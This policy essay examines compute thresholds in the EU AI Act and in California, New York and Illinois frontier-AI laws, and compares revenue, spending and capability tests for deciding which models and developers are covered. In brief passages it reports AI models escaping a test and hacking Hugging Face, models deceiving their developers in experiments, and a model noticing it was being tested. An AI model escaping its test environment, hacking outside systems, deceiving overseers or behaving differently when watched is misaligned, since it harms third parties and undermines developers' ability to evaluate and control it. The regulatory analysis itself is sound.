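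A Commission spokesperson told reporters that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened", according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the test. The rule's weakness is that it measures the compute used for a modification rather than the resulting change in risk. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny share of the original compute, yet it may change the model's risk more than compute-heavy training on medical terminology. The Commission calls the threshold fraction "indicative", which leaves it some room to treat such a case differently.

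### The numbers the Commission can move by itself

The Act does not say how much compute makes a model "general-purpose", so the Commission set a threshold. It raised the figure from 10^22 in the draft guidelines to 10^23 in the final ones, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission made this tenfold increase after one consultation, without a vote. It explained that its examples of smaller models had come from universities and non-profit researchers, whom it did not think the Act was meant to cover.

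The guidelines base the threshold of 10^23 FLOP on eight models of around one billion parameters. Size alone does little to determine which models exceed it. One with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the threshold, while another with only 600 million used 1.3 × 10^23 and exceeds it, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens. The Commission also considers what a model can do, so one that exceeds the threshold but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

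The 10^25 figure is in the Act, so changing it takes a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their companies. Experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice also asked for a higher figure, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). They wanted the top-tier duties to concentrate on the most advanced models, and a fixed threshold catches more models every year. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But by April the Commission had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming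 test* (2026).

The Commission can achieve some of the effects of changing the threshold by changing how compute is counted. If it stopped counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, for example, some developers would drop out of the top tier, and neither Parliament nor the Council could object. The Commission already warns in its guidelines that the list of exceptions may change as technology evolves.

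### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want compute to work like a first medical screening, which is cheap and often wrong but helps decide who needs a proper examination. They do not think it should settle how dangerous a model is. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model. The test results would then determine which safeguards the model needs, and the developer could drop precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

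The reasoning is that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are light and easy to reverse. If a threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, its developer loses some time on paperwork and tests, but would lose far more if the threshold kept the model off the market. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. Heim and Koessler would not use compute for problems such as biased hiring or copyright infringement, which small models can also cause.

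By this standard, Executive Order 14110 did well because it mainly required reports. The AI Act goes further and requires developers of top-tier models to reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure, regardless of test results. Heim and Koessler hoped that codes of practice would adjust these duties to those results.

The Act also lets a developer contest the classification by arguing that its model, despite passing 10^25, lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers a risky model risky even when it is well protected. The guidelines treat "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time, so the developer of a model that only just passes 10^25 in late 2026 would have a reasonable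 argument.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024. She objected that governments had given no good reason for the numbers they chose, and that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Small models were already outperforming much larger ones from a year or two before because of better data and training methods. She pointed out that scaling laws predict a model's average error much better than they predict its specific abilities, and a regulator worried about bioweapons needs to predict those abilities. She also thought that techniques such as distillation made it hard even to define which compute should count.

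Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. They concede that compute is a very crude proxy, but say that nothing better is available before training and that a first filter does not need to be precise. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

Their reply works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. Second-stage tests can correct the mistake of flagging a harmless model, but a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches that stage unless the law provides another way in. The AI Act does so by letting the Commission designate models under Annex XIII. Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 had no such route for individual models, though officials could have changed the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, which appeared within six months of Hooker's paper,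 was the kind of model she had in mind.

Hooker did not want to abandon thresholds entirely. One of her suggestions was to cover a fixed share of the models released each year, such as those with the most compute, so that the threshold would move with the industry. This would stop the category from growing every year, but it would also lose some of the predictability that made compute attractive as a measure. A developer planning a training run could calculate its own compute and still not know whether the law would apply, because that would depend on what its competitors trained.

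## Why a fixed compute threshold captures different models each year

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has stayed the same since negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, but the set of models above it keeps changing. Developers use more compute for training each year, so more models cross the threshold. They also learn to get the same ability out of less compute, so a new model can match one that was above the threshold in 2023 but be trained with too little compute to cross it. The first trend tends to make the category over-inclusive and the second under-inclusive, and both can happen in the same year.

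### More models above the threshold

By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and two had used more than 10^26, according to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The paper also forecasts how far these numbers will rise by the end of 2028.

They began with the total compute available for AI. One analysis put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while an estimate based on past training runs put it at 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that training models for release would take 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research and to running finished models.

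Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. By their figures, about 90% of it in 2023 went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, which used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That group received about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for six models averaging 2 × 10^25. The pattern had been fairly steady since 2017, so they assumed it would continue, and they allowed the largest run to use between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. Their simulation added randomly chosen models to each size band until the band's compute ran out, then counted how many exceeded each threshold.

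| Threshold | April 2025 | Forecast (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 in total | 165 in total by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 in total | 81 in total by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | – | 14 to 16 new models a year, 2025 to 2028 | 6 to 35 a year |

Kumar and Manning expect more new models to cross each of the two fixed thresholds every year than the year before. If every developer used four times as much compute as last year, a company that trained its last model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would use 1.2 × 10^25 for its next one. That model would cross the EU's threshold even if the company were no closer to the leading companies.

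These figures are not forecasts of a regulator's caseload, because some of the models will never be available in the EU and Kumar and Manning did not count companies that modify someone else's model. Their data covers only "notable" models, such as those widely cited or expensive to train, so they regard their medians as closer to a lower bound.

A month later, the research group Epoch AI, which maintains that database, published its own estimates in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates would give about 120 at the start of 2029, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. Even for 2027, less than two years away at the time, Epoch AI's pessimistic and optimistic scenarios ranged from about 10 to 80 models.

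Epoch AI counts a model and its later versions as one model if they share an original training run. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. A law that counted each released version separately would cover more models than projected.

### The same ability for less compute

To measure the second trend, researchers need to compare models released years apart, but most tests become too easy within months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using this formula:

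score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability on that test. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 73%. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

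On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The researchers then used training compute data to estimate how much of this progress came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. They concluded that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year, according to Epoch AI's summary, also titled *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

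If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, it will take 10^26 / 6^t after t years. It reaches 10^25 when 6^t equals 10:

t = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

A sixfold gain each year compounds to 216-fold over three years. Matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would therefore take about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP in December 2026, less than half the 10^23 at which the European Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose.

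The last figure is probably too low, because some improvements work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which one technique improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and four times at 10^25 FLOP. An estimate based on the largest models may therefore exaggerate how much smaller ones have gained.

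Others think sixfold is too slow. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a rate ten times higher, at which the tenfold drop would take less than seven months. A commenter objected that the result depended mostly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

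The commenter's point is fair if the aim is to measure how fast the best methods improve. But a regulator has more reason to care about the higher figure, because it wants to know how soon other developers can match a worrying model with little compute, even if that model was trained inefficiently.

### Training and use that the count misses

After pretraining, developers train models with reinforcement learning, which can make them much more capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on this in December 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figures compare models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning.

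| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. A regulator that counted only pretraining compute, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would probably have seen little difference between them. The EU also counts compute used for reinforcement learning, so its total would reflect some of the change. It is hard to tell how much, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

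The EU's count leaves out the compute used to run finished models for customers and the compute used in research experiments, on which developers spend heavily. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that pays for running models for customers, and some goes into finding better training methods, which reduce the compute the next model needs. A developer can therefore use far more compute overall without any one model coming closer to the threshold.

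### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Kaplan's figures come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December. The article responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers slow down by adopting common limits based partly on pretraining loss. But its most important disclosure for lawmakers was about compute.

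Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many "used considerably less", according to a statement quoted in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). According to the same discussion, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. These models therefore stay below 10^26 even with that stage counted.

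Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research or ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, and "most" allows exceptions. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. He had previously guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 and now uses a figure about a quarter as large. The disclosure is also consistent with Ryan Greenblatt's speculation, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, that Mythos took about 10^27.

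The forecasts of model counts rely partly on outside estimates of this kind. If outsiders have also overestimated the compute used in other developers' runs, the number of models above 10^26 may be rising more slowly than Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning expected. Their counts also leave out models that developers don't release. Kaplan's charts include three such models from August to November 2026. The last scored 186.3 on the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

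### A law at 10^26 and a law at 10^25

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The implications of Kaplan's disclosure for such a law depend on whether a duty applies to a model or to its developer. The developer in this table is invented.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Covered at 10^26? | Covered at 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
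| Mid-size | 6 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Small | 8 × 10^24 | No | No |

With the threshold at 10^26, the flagship brings the developer under the law. The developer then has to meet any duties that apply to the whole company, such as publishing a safety policy. But a duty to report on each covered model before release would apply to the flagship and not the mid-size model, even if the mid-size model were better at hacking than last year's flagship.

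Now suppose the company finds a more efficient method and trains its next flagship model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law counts only current models, the company is no longer covered, even though its products have improved. If the law also counts past models, the company stays covered, but a new competitor that used the same method from the start would never be covered.

Anthropic is probably in the first of these positions. The company is covered if at least one of its models exceeded 10^26, but most of the models it released in 2026 are not covered. Kaplan's prediction about staying at the frontier below 10^26 describes a company that might not be covered at all.

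*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. McCandlish says the incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). An incident could fall outside the law even at a company the law covers, if the model involved was below the threshold.

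The disclosure leaves unclear whether a model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because "considerably less" than 10^26 could be above or below it. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models than one of 10^26, so at least some are probably in between. The EU's duties for the top tier apply model by model, so a developer with one model above 10^25 does not have to meet them for its smaller models unless the Commission designates those separately.

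### The EU's duty to keep the figure current

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The Commission judges when a change is necessary. It may raise or lower the threshold and may also add benchmarks.

The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make models below the threshold more capable.

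The Act's wording supports France, Germany and the experts who asked for a higher threshold. It ties the top tier to the most advanced models, and a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 may be well behind them.

The argument against raising the threshold is that such a model may be far behind its competitors and still be much more capable than anything the legislators had seen. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the model would match what a developer in December 2023 could have achieved only with about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Whether it belongs in the top tier depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger begins at a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, it does not go away when a competitor releases something better. If the danger comes mainly from abilities that nobody has studied or prepared for, it makes sense to concentrate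 on the newest models and drop older ones from the category.

Anthropic's disclosure makes a tenfold increase hard to defend on either view. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed some of the models that were advancing the frontier in 2026, and those models would stay in the top tier under the French and German argument. A smaller increase might be reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing how far below 10^26 those models were. The Commission is better placed to judge, because developers have to notify it when a model crosses 10^25.

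The Commission had planned to review the threshold in 2026, but it still appeared to be 10^25 in early December. Any new figure would start going out of date during the three to six months that Parliament and the Council have to object to it. At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about 36% in three months and 59% in six.

### What each remedy would fix

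Raising the threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, would only about halve the number of models covered at the end of 2028, from 165 to 81 on Kumar and Manning's median projections. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027, roughly the number that were already above 10^25 in April 2025. On that projection, the tenfold increase would offset less than two years of growth in the number of models.

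Lowering the threshold also helps only briefly. A cut from 10^26 to 10^25 keeps models of a given ability in the category for about 15 more months. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has called for this cut in American rules for large developers. McCandlish says a lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

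David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower figure. In October he warned that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. In late November he said the cost would fall on smaller developers and favour the best-funded laboratories. He put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold of 10^25, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

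The 10^27 figure may be right for the largest models, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 were under 10^26 FLOP, and possibly under 10^25. Sacks is more persuasive about the trend. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million, which many start-ups can afford. An exemption based on company size would protect most of them if the bill includes it and it keeps pace with their growth.

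A relative threshold would set the cutoff as a fraction of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year, a number steady enough for an agency to plan its staffing around. But the regulator would need to know the size of the largest run, which developers usually keep secret. Models would also drop out of the category whenever someone trained a larger one, even though they were no safer than before.

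The relative threshold also doesn't account for efficiency. If the largest run so far took 10^27 FLOP, as Greenblatt guessed for Mythos, a cutoff at a tenth of that, or 10^26, would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. A developer that wasted a lot of compute on a mediocre model could raise the cutoff for everyone else. This remedy is better at controlling how many models fall into the category than which ones.

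As the most advanced models improve, more providers of models just above the EU's 10^25 threshold should be able to rebut the presumption that their models pose systemic risk. Rebuttals can exempt models that the threshold wrongly captures without changing the threshold itself, but someone has to examine each request, and the number of possible requests grows with the number of models. Rebuttals don't address dangerous models below the threshold, which the Commission can designate only if it learns of the danger.

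Benchmarks could correct both kinds of error, and Heim and Koessler also want regulators to supplement compute with other measures as the technology changes. Kaplan regards one possible measure, pretraining loss, as an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. A loss limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. He also worries that developers would lose little by making their loss look worse than it is, because customers do not pay for a low loss. To make a finished model look weaker on tests of its abilities, developers would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

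Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic ran automated tests on four models that went through later training at the same time. The larger the model, the less misaligned behaviour it showed, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Kaplan's objection would also apply to a compute threshold that left out reinforcement learning.

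An index of a finished model's abilities avoids some of these problems but has others. Ho and colleagues describe each model with a single number, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Claude models did better than their number predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images. Similarly, a model with a modest overall score could be unusually good at biology, the ability a regulator might worry about most. Scores also depend on how people run the test. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the versions available to the public, so the scores in its comparison are not fully comparable.

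Benchmarks also come too late to replace compute, since a developer has no scores until there is a model to test.

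## Company size, capability tests and decisions naming single models

Lawmakers who don't want to rely on a compute threshold alone can consider the size of the company that trains the model, consider what the model can do, or let officials name models individually. Three American states have added a company-size test to their compute thresholds. The EU and the US federal government have turned to capabilities and to decisions about single models, though the EU requires far more procedure.

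### How three states arrived at $500 million

California's SB 53 went through three definitions of the developers it covered between July and September 2025. The July version, by Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written the vetoed SB 1047, covered any developer that had trained a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) with more than 10^26 operations. Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, promised that the bill would apply only to "a small number of well-resourced companies", but the July definition depended only on compute.

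The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue test at a hearing on 16 July. Its hearing analysis, *SB 53* (2025), explains that a floor of $100 million a year would spare smaller startups, and cites Anthropic, which had mentioned the same figure in a proposal nine days before the hearing. By September the floor was $500 million, and the bill again covered companies above the compute threshold but below the revenue floor, with lighter duties.

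It is unclear who asked for the higher figure. The final floor analysis, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), lists the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet among the opponents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill. The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, criticized a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", although the $100 million in the July amendment applied to revenue, not compute cost.

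| Version | Lighter duties | Full duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, early July 2025 | – | Trained a model above 10^26 |
| SB 53, after the July hearing | – | Above 10^26, and revenue over $100 million |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26, and revenue over $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | – | Spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million in total |
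| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26, and revenue over $500 million |
| Illinois act, July 2026 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26, and revenue over $500 million |

The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a basic report on each new frontier model, covering topics such as its intended uses, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. According to the Senate analysis, the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation also applies only to large developers.

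A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so a laboratory that earns $40 million counts as large if its parent company earns $2 billion. A developer that has begun a training run and intends to pass 10^26 is already covered. A developer whose newer models are all smaller seems to stay covered, because the law refers to anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. A bank that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not covered, since the bank's own computation would have to reach the threshold.

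The revenue test does nothing about capable models trained below 10^26. The law merely encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving them.

New York first defined large developers by their spending on computing rather than their revenue. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act applied that label to developers whose computing costs had passed $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million overall. A frontier model had to use more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing, but the act also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model.

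Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite, which became law in March 2026. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. National Law Review traces the $500 million figure to Hochul's negotiations. The rewrite also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

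The rewrite both widened and narrowed the category. It removed the $100 million cost floor, so a model that passes 10^26 operations is now a frontier model even if it cost less than that to train. It also removed the distillation clause, so a large company's small model no longer counts, even if it was distilled from a larger one. The top group of companies is now defined by revenue instead of spending, which excludes well-funded companies with few sales.

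Illinois copied the definition but imposed different duties. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, after votes that MeriTalk reports as 110–0 and 52–5. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights the act's requirement for a yearly independent audit, the first in any state. California's July draft would have required audits from 2030, and New York's original bill also included them, but both legislatures dropped the requirement. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, but many of its duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

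### California's yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It cannot change the definitions itself.

The July draft of California's bill went further, letting the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, but not to include poorly resourced companies or those well behind the frontier. The Senate's September analysis still quotes a letter praising this power from the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, but the bill no longer contained it by then. California therefore needs a new statute to change its threshold, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's by delegated act.

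The Department has to consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies to it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the answer. With a compute threshold, developers can tell early, but outsiders have difficulty checking because developers keep their compute figures secret. Revenue is easy to check for a listed company. A capability test would probably be complicated, hard to apply early and hard for outsiders to check. The Department must also align with any federal definition that Congress or an agency adopts, as far as this fits the law's purposes.

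Two phrases in the law leave room for bigger changes. The definition of a frontier model is meant to cover models "at the frontier", and more efficient training increasingly lets developers build such models with less than 10^26 operations. The definition of a large frontier developer is meant to cover "well-resourced" developers, which can include companies without high sales. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, still treats which companies to cover as a decision California has to make.

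### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that regulation should depend mainly on the company rather than the model. It would cover any company whose yearly spending on AI research or on compute exceeds a set amount. They point out that American law often regulates banks and insurers as companies because risky financial products change quickly.

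They first argue that model thresholds were failing almost as soon as legislators proposed them. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and outperformed its competitors at maths and coding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models at both, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

They also expect disputes over how to count compute. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved checkpoint, someone has to decide whether the lost computation counts. If a model keeps learning after release, running it may also count as training. And if a covered model designs a more efficient architecture, it is unclear whether a cheap model built on that design should be covered too. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states whose laws use the same wording could answer these questions differently. California,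 New York and Illinois now share the wording, but each has its own agency to interpret it.

The argument I find hardest to dismiss concerns what the law is supposed to watch.

Some dangers, such as a leak of algorithmic secrets or an employee sabotaging safety systems, come from a company's conduct rather than from any one model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends that auditors examine whole companies, since a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among that paper's many authors, so it is not independent support.

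Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some duties should still concern particular models, alongside company tests. They leave aside narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims. SB 53 adopts about half of their idea. A developer has duties only once it trains a large enough model, and how heavy those duties are depends on the company's size.

### A laboratory with no revenue

The four companies in this table are invented, and so is the $1 billion spending trigger. The column for the original RAISE Act uses Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations.

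| Company | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | SB 53 as enacted | Original RAISE Act | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Full duties | Covered | Covered |
| New laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Lighter duties | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient developer | 8 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $2 billion | None | Not covered | Covered |
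| Small firm | 10^24 | $30 million | $40 million | None | Not covered | Not covered |

In California, a new laboratory could have billions of dollars from investors and a model as capable as any on the market, and still not have to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes or explain how it protects its model weights from thieves. These duties depend on the company's revenue in the previous calendar year. If the laboratory began selling its model in January 2027 and earned $2 billion that year, the duties would start in January 2028.

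The revenue test is reasonable for harms caused by users, since a laboratory without customers exposes few people to its model. It is poorly suited to the risk that a model's weights are stolen or that the model escapes its developer's control, because neither requires any sales. SB 53 itself counts the storage and internal use of a model as possible sources of catastrophic risk.

A spending trigger works better in this case, but private companies rarely publish what they spend on AI research. A carmaker could also spend over $1 billion on self-driving software without training a general-purpose model. Legislators would have to define which spending counts, and that could become as technical as counting compute.

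None of the tests covers small firms. Even the original RAISE Act would not have covered a small firm that distilled a dangerous ability from a larger model, because its distillation clause applied only to developers that had spent $100 million in total. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings at the start of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary.

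### What Annex XIII measures

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether a model below the compute threshold belongs in the top tier. Only some of them concern capability.

Three of the seven criteria are the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, and its training compute, which officials may estimate from cost, time or energy use. Two more cover what the model can do. One is the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the other is its performance on benchmarks and other evaluations. The evaluations include assessments of how many tasks it can do without further training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use. The last two concern the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business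 users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission can also consider the number of individual users.

The annex gives no weights or pass marks for its criteria. Suppose a developer trains a coding model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model has 12,000 business users in the EU and is unusually good at finding software flaws. The number of users creates a presumption of high market impact, but the Commission would still have to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact match those of top-tier models. One official might stress its hacking ability, while another might point out that it is mediocre at everything else. In Kaplow's terms, the annex is closer to a standard than a rule, even though it contains one precise number.

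Industry groups often prefer capability tests in principle. The Chamber of Progress asked California for a threshold based on capabilities, context and uses. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with companies. This would exclude the harmless models that a compute threshold catches, and it would give companies a say in each update.

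Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a test is ready, because dangerous abilities tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and researchers disagree about how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the main purpose of regulation at this stage is to gather evidence about dangers, which a law cannot do if it applies only after someone has demonstrated a danger.

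### Banning models by their traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI systems based on their capabilities, covering both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill has not become law. In November, the magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the ban would cover existing systems.

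The objection applies more generally because most traits come in degrees. Suppose a law banned any model able to deceive its developer. Researchers have seen models do this in experiments, but they disagree about whether the same models would do it in ordinary use. A model that deceived its developer once in 10,000 contrived tests would arguably have the trait.

Drafters can narrow such wording, as they did in SB 53. It treats a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, the developer only has to report it, so a loose definition would do limited damage, whereas in a ban it could take a harmless product off the market.

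Supporters of a ban could reply that the precursor category is meant to cover systems before they become superintelligent, so some existing models ought to qualify. The sponsors do not seem to have given Reason that answer. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. A narrower ban would shorten the list of traits, but legislators would still have to decide how much help from AI makes a developer's research "self-improvement".

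### How the EU can name a model

The Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a particular model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Act also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models that pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

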